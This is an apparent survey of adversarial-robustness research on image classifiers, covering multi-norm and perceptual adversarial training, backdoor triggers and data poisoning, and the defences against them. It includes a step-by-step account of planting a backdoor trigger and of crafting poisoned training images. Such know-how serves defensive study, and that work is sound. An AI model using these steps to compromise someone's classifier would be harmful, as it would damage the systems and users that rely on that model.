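Union training did much worse on MNIST when the set combined ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. Networks trained against only one of these types of change could resist that type, but a network trained against all three reached only about 50% accuracy. Part of the cause was gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but an attack can't find them by following the gradient.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the gradient masking to the network's first layer, which had learned brightness thresholds like those in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. A simple filter of this kind outputs zero for values up to 0.3 and x − 0.3 for a higher value x. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't push them past the threshold, so the filter gives real protection against that attack. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 10 can raise twelve black pixels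 to 0.8, which gives an output of 0.5 for each. But the filter's gradient is zero at black pixels, so it doesn't direct PGD to raise them. Attacks that use only the network's predictions did find such changes.

Training had the same weakness, because gradient-based attacks supplied the ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples. A network could lower its training loss by hiding the gradient without becoming robust. The ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, although it was much easier to fool. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use gradients, which takes a lot of computation, or extending methods that prove robustness, although the accuracy these methods guarantee is much lower than the accuracy seen in tests.

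### A better search of the union

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, kept gradient-based training but changed the search. Max and avg training run a separate PGD attack for each measure of size, so the ℓ1 search can't build on a promising perturbation that the ℓ∞ search has found. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs one search over all the measures:

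1. From the current perturbation, take one step in the best direction for each measure (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1).
2. Project each result back within the budget for its measure.
3. Keep whichever result gives the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

Maini and colleagues ran gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10, restarting most of them ten times. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets were 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR10.

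| Training | MNIST, all attacks | CIFAR10, all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Max | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 47.0% |

Max training did better than avg training on MNIST but worse on CIFAR10, so a team could not have known in advance which to choose. Max training was also hard to tune on MNIST, where only 10% of the settings tried gave more than 40% accuracy, while about 40% of the settings for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%. Nearly all the networks, regardless of training method, exceeded 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks alone, so a test without gradient-free attacks would have hidden most of the difference.

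The better search removed much of the apparent conflict on CIFAR10. The network trained by multi steepest descent had 48.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 50.7% for the ℓ∞ specialist, and it slightly outperformed the ℓ2 specialist under ℓ2 attacks. On MNIST the gap under ℓ∞ attacks remained large, at 62.7% compared with 90.3%. Poor optimisation therefore explains some of the accuracy lost in union training, but the MNIST gap may reflect a real conflict of the kind Tramèr and Boneh proved for artificial data.

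### Attacks that combine two kinds of change

A union lets the attacker make only one kind of change to each image, but a real attacker might rotate an image slightly and also adjust its pixels. Tramèr and Boneh model this by giving the attacker a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other, so that the combined attack uses no more total budget than a single attack at full strength.

For a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp attacks does no more damage than the stronger attack alone, because the damage from a mixture is a weighted average of the damage from the two full attacks. In the earlier worked case, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 reduced the margin of the classifier with weights (4, −1, 1) by 0.6, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.25 reduced it by 1.0. Using half of each budget reduces it by 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than the ℓ1 attack does alone. The result also holds for networks that behave linearly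 within the two budgets.

Against some linear classifiers, however, an attacker who mixes ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts causes strictly more errors than one who must choose between them. This holds on Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data for any linear classifier that gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest weight (Theorem 4).

Combining a shift and an ℓ∞ change, each at half its budget, can fool a classifier that withstands either one at full budget. A shift lets the attacker replace the strong feature with the worst one within reach, and halving the number of positions within reach usually weakens this attack only a little. The lowest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is still 1.97 below. Suppose an input has a margin of 1.0, and a full shift or a full ℓ∞ change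 would each reduce it by 0.9, so neither succeeds alone. If the half-budget shift still reduces the margin by 0.8 and the half-budget ℓ∞ change reduces it by 0.45, the total reduction is 1.25 and the classifier gets the input wrong.

Neural networks behaved similarly. Tramèr and Boneh tested networks trained on both ℓ∞ changes and rotations with shifts. They applied scaled-down random rotations and shifts to the images, then used the rest of the budget for an ℓ∞ attack on each result. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10. On MNIST, the networks misclassified a quarter of the images under the mixed attack that they had classified correctly under each attack separately. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, roughly as the linear analysis predicts.

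### Measuring change by what people can see

Union training, which trains a network against a list of attacks, may not protect it against attacks outside that list. Kang and colleagues concluded that training against more attacks did not easily improve a network's robustness to unforeseen ones. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore tried to define the perturbation set S without a list, as every change too small for a person to notice.

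No formula gives visible difference exactly, so they used an existing estimate called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It compares how an image network responds to two pictures:

1. Feed both pictures through the network and record the activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each position in the image.
2. Scale the activations at every position to length 1, and divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
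3. Join the results from all layers into one long list, φ(x), for each picture.
4. Take the ℓ2 distance between the two lists.

To check LPIPS distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an older image network, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the difference.

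Perceptual adversarial training uses the same min-max objective as before, with S now containing every image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. Projecting back into this set is difficult because a neural network defines its boundary. The training attack instead maximises

loss − λ · max(0, LPIPS distance − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the set and grows steadily outside it. The full attack adjusts λ until the result stays within the limit. The faster version used in training skips that search and sometimes exceeds the limit, which is acceptable in training but would make a test unfair. Laidlaw and colleagues computed the distance with either AlexNet or the network being trained. With the second option, the definition of distance changes as the network learns.

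The tests used ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The attacks included JPEG changes, a warping attack that moves pixels, and a recolouring attack, with budgets chosen so that people noticed each attack about equally often. The table lists accuracies, and perceptual training used none of the five attacks shown.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
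| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

This is the strongest case for robustness transfer in image classifiers. The better perceptual network withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the ℓ2-trained network. Most of the gain came from better resistance to warping and recolouring, since ℓ2 training already did about as well on the other three attacks. The perceptual network was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained network under ℓ∞ attacks and 9 points less accurate on unaltered images.

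Laidlaw and colleagues also report that perceptual training raises average accuracy on unseen attacks by about 15 points, which overstates the advantage. The other networks' averages include the group's own perceptual attack, on which those networks scored almost nothing, while the perceptual networks' averages exclude it because they trained on it. On the four attacks that neither network trained on, the ℓ2-trained network averages 39.2% and the better perceptual network 48.6%, a gap of about 9 points.

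On CIFAR10, perceptual training matched union training without using any of the attacks in the test. A network given max training on all four of those attacks withstood all of them on 21.4% of images. Perceptual training with a distance computed from the network itself reached 21.9% in a quarter of the training time, with slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images (82.4% against 84.0%). Perceptual training with a distance computed from AlexNet reached 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 71.6%.

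The networks had not been trained on these attacks, but most of the changes the attacks make fall within or close to the perceptual set. Nearly every image vulnerable to ℓ2 changes or warping was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. Equally visible attacks have very different ℓp distances, so an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 set would need a huge budget to cover them all. The experiment therefore shows that a better-chosen S covers more attacks, but it is weaker evidence about robustness to changes outside S, such as a conspicuous patch that leaves the object recognisable.

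Training had covered a much wider range of changes, but the networks were also weak against the worst changes inside that range. The full perceptual attack cut accuracy to 2.4% for the most robust ImageNet-100 network and 9.8% for the most robust CIFAR10 network. The CIFAR10 network had trained with AlexNet distances, the same measure that limited the attack.

### Scores since 2024

Accuracy against known attacks has risen a lot. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a score if someone finds a more effective attack. On CIFAR10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the original network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The leader, a 2024 network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, scores 73.71%. It also classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so its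 robustness comes with little loss of accuracy. It still misclassifies more than a quarter of images under attack, at a budget researchers have worked on since 2017. The RobustBench table has no entry from 2025 or later.

Some of this progress carried over to attacks that the networks had not trained on. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images, using only ℓ∞ attacks. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. On ImageNet, the network reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 under ℓ1 attacks. The accuracy gap between ℓ∞ attacks and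 the other two types therefore narrowed by roughly 1.5 to 3 points, although the earlier records may belong to different networks.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of adapting existing networks of 5 to 90 million parameters to six image datasets, all using ℓ∞ attacks in training. The tests also included ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and 11 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, often did best when they had first been trained on a large labelled collection. When computing power was scarce, starting from an adversarially trained network worked better. Because the networks and training sets were small, this advice may not apply to networks as large as the one Wang and colleagues trained.

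The evidence that the gap is narrowing comes mostly from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which are similar to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. There is much less evidence of narrowing for warping, simulated weather and overlaid patterns, and scores on the 2023 revision of Kang and colleagues' benchmark were low. RobustBench doesn't provide that evidence, because it ranks models on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions but not on unforeseen attacks.

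Adversarially trained networks can do worse than standard ones even on ordinary corruptions, which are not optimised to fool a network. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a standard CIFAR10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three ℓ∞-trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions, so the average can hide a serious weakness to one of them.

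Some researchers have turned to adversarial purification, which tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image before it reaches the classifier, often with a model that generates images. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), which proposes a purification method, found that purification generalised well to unseen attacks, while adversarial training, including Laidlaw and colleagues' version, remained limited. When the perturbation set stayed the same and only the attack algorithm changed, adversarially trained networks gave more consistent results than purification. Purification can also depend heavily on its training data. When the image-generating model was trained on CIFAR10, accuracy dropped significantly on CIFAR100, with or without an attack.

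Another response is to update the classifier as new attacks appear, as in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). This suits contests like the one Kang and colleagues describe, in which advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. But Kamath and colleagues found that new training can undo the old, so a team that updates a classifier this way needs to repeat the old tests as well as run the new one.

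## Backdoors in image classifiers, 2020–2023

A backdoor attack starts in the training data and takes effect later, when the attacker adds a trigger to an input. Experiments between 2020 and 2023 found that adversarial training sometimes made a network ignore the trigger, but could also make a backdoor much easier to plant. Some protection might be expected because adding the trigger resembles an ordinary adversarial attack, and adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer under small changes.

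### How an attacker plants a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a digit classifier to read any digit as a 7 on command.

1. The attacker chooses a target class, here 7, and a trigger, such as a small white square in the bottom-right corner.
2. The attacker picks some training images to poison. In a dirty-label attack they show other digits, and the attacker relabels them as 7. In a clean-label attack they really are 7s and keep their labels.
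3. The attacker adds the square to these images and returns them to the training data.
4. The victim trains the network as usual. Nearly every image with the square has the label 7, so the network can lower its loss by treating the square as a sign of a 7.
5. Later, the attacker adds the square to a picture of a 4, and the network answers 7. Without the square it answers 4, so an ordinary accuracy test reveals nothing.

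A patch trigger replaces the pixels in one small area and leaves the rest alone. A whole-image trigger changes the entire picture slightly, for example by blending in a second picture:

new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × trigger pixel

If a pixel has brightness 0.50 in the original image and 1.00 in the trigger, a patch raises it to 1.00, while blending with α = 0.1 raises it only to 0.55.

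Clean labels make the attack harder, because the network can recognise the poisoned 7s by their shape and so relies less on the square. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) describes this as competition, in which learning the real features of a class weakens what the network learns about the trigger.

### A trigger inside the perturbation set

Adversarial training is most likely to stop a backdoor when the trigger lies within the perturbation set used in training. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, tested this case on MNIST with a dirty-label attack. Their trigger was an X in the top-left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, and they trained with PGD at the same ℓ∞ budget. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the attack success rate was 100% for an ordinary network and 0% for the adversarially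 trained one. With 30% poisoned, the rates were 100% and 5%.

The clean images explain the result. A poisoned image might show a 4 with an X and have the false label 0. But the training data also contain many clean 4s, and because the X fits within the budget, the worst-case loss on each of them covers the same digit with an X added. A network that classified images with an X as 0 would do badly on all of those 4s, so training favors a network that ignores the X, even though its predictions then don't match the false labels on the poisoned images. The training errors fit this account. The adversarially trained network's predictions differed from 2% of the training labels when no images were poisoned, 7% when 5% were poisoned and 33% when 30% were.

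A high training loss can be a sign that someone has tampered with the training data. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, a team that minimises the worst-case loss will either obtain a network that resists the backdoor or see a loss high enough to justify rejecting the data. One condition is that the team knows the set of changes from which the attacker picks the trigger.

### When adversarial training helped the attacker

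Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested triggers that exceeded the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. Their clean-label attack placed a patch in the bottom-right corner of the image, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. They trained the networks with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1.0, so the PGD attack used in training could neither create nor remove the trigger.

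The attack poisoned 5% of the training images, all from the target class. MNIST and CIFAR10 have ten classes, so about half of the target class carried the trigger. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so half of one class is about 0.05% of its images. Backdoor success below is the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to the target class.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
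|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On all three datasets, the adversarial training that protected against PGD made the backdoor far more effective. On ImageNet, an attack that almost always failed against an ordinary network succeeded about two-thirds of the time against an adversarially trained one.

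In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Weng and colleagues, one reviewer objected that poisoning half of a class was not very realistic. When the attack poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR10 images, a tenth of the target class, adversarial training still raised its success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. A single-pixel trigger succeeded on 69.8% of images against the adversarially trained CIFAR10 network and 31.1% against the ordinary one. In the paper's supplement, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget raised the success rate to 99.9% on CIFAR10 and 54.1% on ImageNet.

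A mathematical guarantee of robustness did not help either. Weng and colleagues tested interval bound propagation, a method that starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and calculates the range each layer can then produce. Training adjusts the weights so that even the worst output in that range favours the correct class. On MNIST, the method proved that no permitted change could alter the answer for 84.1% of test images, yet backdoor success rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR10, with only 0.5% of the images poisoned, backdoor success rose from 81.8% to 100%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.7% to 50.8%. The proofs remain valid, but they cover only ℓ∞ changes within the budget, which excludes the patch.

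These increases all come from clean-label attacks. In ordinary networks, dirty-label patches already succeeded on 100% of CIFAR10 images and 98.1% of ImageNet images, so adversarial training could hardly have made them more effective.

### Why robust networks learned the trigger

Weng and colleagues looked for the cause in saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's answer. On an ImageNet example, the adversarially trained network relied more on large, recognisable features. Ordinary networks also use faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the network depends more on features that such perturbations cannot reverse. A high-contrast patch that always appears with the same label is one such feature. It acts like the strong feature in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial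 data, which an ℓ∞ attacker could not reverse, but here a backdoor attacker has planted it.

The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the measurements but were less convinced by the explanation, which one of them considered too weak because it rested on a single image example. The meta-reviewer, summarising the panel's judgement, questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description of the finding. In the meta-reviewer's view, the results showed that robust models rely on different features and are therefore more likely to pick up triggers consistent with the class label.

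The meta-review's narrower account fits the evidence better. If robustness to adversarial examples always reduced robustness to backdoors, adversarial training should not have defeated Manoj and Blum's trigger. An account based on features can explain both results, because the training attack could add or remove the faint X but not the patch. The broader reading has still persisted. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several studies as showing that models made robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

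On the feature account, a feature is robust if it survives the changes in S, whether or not people notice it. One of Weng and colleagues' triggers set the blue component of a few pixels to zero. They describe this as a non-robust feature from a human point of view, yet adversarial training raised the trigger's success from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR10. The change may be hard for people to notice, but a pixel with a blue value of 120 loses 120 brightness levels, fifteen times the training budget of 8, so the training attack can't undo it.

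*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compared networks that learn their own features with networks whose features stay frozen during training. For the same share of poisoned images, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the networks that learned their own features.

### Finding and removing the backdoor

The features that a robust network learns also affect other defences. Some defences look for unusual activity inside an auxiliary network to find poisoned images before the final training run. Weng and colleagues tested one called spectral signatures, which removes the images whose internal activity lies furthest from the average for their class. Of the images it removed, 81.6% were poisoned in a dirty-label attack on an ordinary CIFAR10 network, compared with 50.1% in the clean-label attack with adversarial training.

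The lower figure is no better than chance, because half of the target class was poisoned and removing images at random would also have given about 50%. When 10% or 5% of the class was poisoned, the figures were 10.6% and 5.2%, again almost exactly what chance would give.

Neural Cleanse, a method for repairing a network after training, worked much better in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, where it had been weak against complicated triggers. It reconstructs the likely trigger from the network itself, adds it to images from every class, and trains the network briefly on them so that the trigger no longer predicts any class. On CIFAR10, it cut the success rate of a complex watermark trigger from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the success rate fell from 96.3% to 39.8% in the ordinary network and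 from 49.7% to 4.0% in the adversarially trained one. The trigger reconstructed from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real one.

Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with this kind of repair. But their comparison doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed, because the ordinary networks faced dirty-label attacks and the robust ones faced clean-label attacks. The type of attack might explain some of the difference in both the detection and the repair experiments.

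### Choosing training changes that disrupt the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, argued that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on which perturbations the training uses. They trained CIFAR10 networks with several perturbation sets and budgets against both patch and whole-image triggers. One set was spatial, meaning that the training attack moved pixels to new positions instead of altering their values directly. The budget limited how much the attack could warp the image.

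The patch in the table below was a 3 × 3 checkerboard added to 0.5% of the training images, which kept their correct labels. The whole-image trigger was a Hello Kitty picture blended into 5% of the images, which were given false labels. The random changes were a control to test whether searching for the worst case mattered, and the table shows the random-change rows with accuracy closest to that of the adversarially trained networks.

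| Trigger and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Patch, ℓ∞ at 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch, spatial at 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch, random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended, ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended, random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

Each kind of training stopped one trigger and largely failed against the other. Spatial training almost eliminated the patch backdoor, but the blended trigger still succeeded roughly 80% of the time. Gao and colleagues conjecture that moving pixels distorts a small patch so badly that the network can't rely on it. The blended trigger, which is spread over the whole image, presumably survives a slight warp.

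For ℓ∞ training, a rough calculation shows why the blended trigger was easier to stop. Suppose a network detects a trigger by adding up the changes it makes to individual pixels, with equal weight on each. An ℓ∞ attack can then cancel this share of the signal:

share cancelled = ε ÷ (average change that the trigger makes to each pixel it affects)

A budget of 4 brightness levels cancels 40% of the signal from a blended trigger that moves a typical pixel by 10 levels, but even a budget of 12 cancels less than 5% of the signal from a patch that moves its pixels by 255. These percentages don't depend on the number of pixels, so the patch's small size gives it no disadvantage. Training can weaken a trigger that isn't entirely inside the perturbation set, but only if the training changes are large enough to interfere with it.

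### An unresolved result at larger budgets

ℓ∞ training did eventually stop the patch in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a budget of 16/255, backdoor success fell to nearly zero, although accuracy also fell to about 70%. They concluded that Weng and colleagues' findings were incomplete because they had ignored the effect of the budget.

That criticism is only partly fair. The supplement by Weng and colleagues includes a CIFAR10 network trained at 16/255, and the backdoor still succeeded on 100% of images. Weng and colleagues poisoned about half of the target class, while Gao and colleagues poisoned a twentieth. A large budget may therefore stop a patch only when the attacker has poisoned few images, though the networks and training settings also differed. The calculation above doesn't explain the defence's success at 16/255, since that budget cancels only about 6% of a black-to-white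 patch.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for patches that already act as triggers in networks trained on clean data, and found a similar dependence on the budget. In ImageNet networks adversarially trained with small ℓ2 budgets, the search consistently found patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time. At a budget of 5.0, an effective patch had to be larger than the paper's size limit for a realistic trigger.

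### Composite adversarial training

A defender usually doesn't know what trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of change to the training images. Unlike max training, their composite adversarial training applies both to every image. It warps the image to raise the loss, adds an ℓ∞ perturbation, and trains the network on the result with the image's given label.

Composite training with a spatial budget of 0.025 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 cut average backdoor success across seven attacks on CIFAR10 from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no attack succeeded on more than 5.48% of images. Average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, a large loss for a team that may never face an attacker. On CIFAR100, average success fell from 97.85% to 5.46% and accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%, but one blended trigger still worked on 22.88% of images.

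Neural attention distillation, an alternative to composite training, kept more accuracy on CIFAR10. It left average backdoor success at 7.77% and accuracy at 88.20%. Unlike composite training, it requires a small set of images that the defender knows are clean, which matters when a team collects all its data from the internet.

It mattered which changes were combined. Spatial changes worked about equally well when paired with ℓ∞, ℓ2 or perceptual changes. Pairing ℓ∞ with perceptual changes stopped the whole-image triggers but not the patches. The perceptual training of Laidlaw and colleagues had transferred best to unseen attacks on already trained networks, but its protection did not extend to a small, conspicuous patch in poisoned training data.

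In a longer journal version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues reached the same main conclusions but reported more exceptions. They added two attacks and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and raised the composite budgets to 0.05 and 4/255. Composite training now brought the success rate of almost every attack on CIFAR10 below 10%. The exception was a whole-image trigger of faint sinusoidal stripes, whose success rate fell a lot but stayed above 10%. ℓ∞ training by itself could stop this attack, but only with a budget of 12/255, which left accuracy at about 78%. Composite training was also less effective when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the images with the patch, reducing backdoor success without eliminating it.

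In the journal version, mixing each worst-case change with a random one, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, recovered 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy and barely affected the protection. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the protection mostly disappeared.

### Testing the explanation with other patches

If protection depends on disrupting the trigger, training on patches should work best when those patches resemble the attacker's. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) deals mainly with poisoning that needs no trigger, but it includes a relevant test. The attacker planted a 4 × 4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, in 5% of the CIFAR10 training images. The defender, who did not know the patch, pasted other patches onto images during training.

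| Patches used in training | Success of noise trigger | Success of logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| Patches optimised to be the worst case | 62.7% | 79.9% |

Noise patches protected well against the noise trigger and only slightly against the logo, as the explanation predicts. Pieces of real images, which contain edges, colours and shapes as well as texture, protected against both, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed above 91%. It is more surprising that the optimised patches failed, since searching for the worst case had worked better than random changes in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Geiping and colleagues note that finding the worst patch is a difficult optimisation problem, so their search may have produced poor patches.

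CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into training images, may not protect against every patch attack. Geiping and colleagues planted their trigger in images of a single class. In the journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues found that CutMix weakened clean-label patch attacks but that its results against dirty-label ones were "far from satisfactory".

### Triggers designed to survive

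An attacker may know about any of these defences. Gao and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that adjusted the poisoned images to plant a backdoor in an adversarially trained network. It succeeded on less than 3% of images against ℓ∞ training at 8/255. But the attack was weak to begin with, since even its strongest version reached only 48.68% against a network with no defence. They suggest that the optimisation problem was too hard for their method. They also report results only for ℓ∞ training, so the experiment doesn't show how spatial or composite training would fare against an adaptive attack.

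Spatial training relies on many triggers being fragile, so such an attacker could start by strengthening the trigger. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) had already shown that a fixed trigger may fail if its appearance or location changes at test time, and had proposed a way to make triggers tolerate such changes. A follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), reports that strengthened triggers can survive variation in real scenes where standard ones fail. Weng and colleagues also planted patches in randomly chosen corners, and these still succeeded on 95.1% of images against their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR10 network. Invisible triggers may be harder to strengthen, since *SFIBA* (2025) finds that shifting one at test time effectively eliminates the backdoor.

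Some triggers would also survive both parts of composite training. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), lists natural objects such as glasses among the triggers an attacker can use. A slight warp and a faint pixel change would leave a pair of glasses intact, so if composite training works by disrupting triggers, it should give little protection against this one.

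According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of ways to repair backdoored networks, later defences design the training attack to imitate a trigger instead of using ordinary adversarial examples as a substitute. One method compares two classifiers and keeps only the perturbations that make both give the same wrong answer, because a planted trigger is more likely to do this than a typical adversarial example.

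## Poisoning image classifiers without a trigger, 2021–2023

Some poisoning attacks need no trigger. An availability attack lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs until it is nearly useless. A targeted attack changes the network's output on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the resulting model approves the loan. Adversarial training protects well against many availability attacks, and a theorem explains why. It protects less well when the attacker designs the poison to work against adversarial training. Defending against targeted attacks required a different version of the method.

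The person who poisons the data need not be malicious. Someone who posts photographs online may alter them slightly to keep a company that collects them without permission from training a useful model on them. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples. In this case, the owner of the photographs is the "attacker" and the company is the "defender".

### Adversarial examples as training data

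In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) built an availability attack from ordinary adversarial examples. They trained a "crafting" network on clean images, then used 250 steps of PGD to alter every training image until the crafting network got it wrong. No pixel changed by more than 8/255, and every image kept its correct label. A new network trained on the altered CIFAR10 images classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Training on clean data gave 94.56%, and adding random noise of the same size lowered that only to 90.52%.

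The poisoned images stay the same throughout training, so the network can learn the perturbations themselves. Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples with correct labels, but it computes new perturbations against the current network at every step, so the network has no fixed pattern to rely on.

Those perturbations mislead because they carry features of other classes. Suppose the attack alters photographs of dogs until the crafting network classifies them as cats. The photographs are still labelled "dog", but they now contain faint patterns that networks associate with cats. A network trained on them learns to associate these patterns with dogs, and it later classifies clean photographs of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by relabelling each poisoned image with the wrong class that the crafting network had assigned to it. Training on the new labels raised accuracy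 on clean test images from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the perturbations contained useful information about the wrong classes.

On ImageNet, the attack worked best when it pushed all the images of a class toward the same wrong class. Accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%, or to 3.57% with half the budget. In a face-recognition test, the attack altered only the photographs of the people it was meant to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

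An attacker who controls only part of the data does much less harm. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned half of the CIFAR10 images, the network reached 92.20% accuracy, compared with 92.48% when they trained it on the clean half alone. The poisoned images didn't help the network learn, but they barely lowered the accuracy it gained from the clean ones.

Fowl and colleagues also tried seven defences against a fully poisoned CIFAR10. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01%, and none of the other six reached 25%. CutMix, which had weakened some patch backdoors, left accuracy at 10.09%.

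### Why adversarial training limits the damage

The adversarial training objective treats every label as correct, which is a weakness when an attacker can supply false labels. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that when the labels are correct, the same objective limits the damage that poisoning can do. Let x be an original image, x′ its poisoned copy and y their shared label, and suppose the attacker changed each image by at most ε. Their Theorem 1 states that for any classifier and any data distribution,

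average of L(θ, x, y) over the original data ≤ average over the poisoned data of [ the maximum over r of size at most ε of L(θ, x′ + r, y) ]

The defender tries to make the right-hand side small through adversarial training on the poisoned data. The left-hand side is the ordinary loss on clean data, which the defender cares about but can't measure directly.

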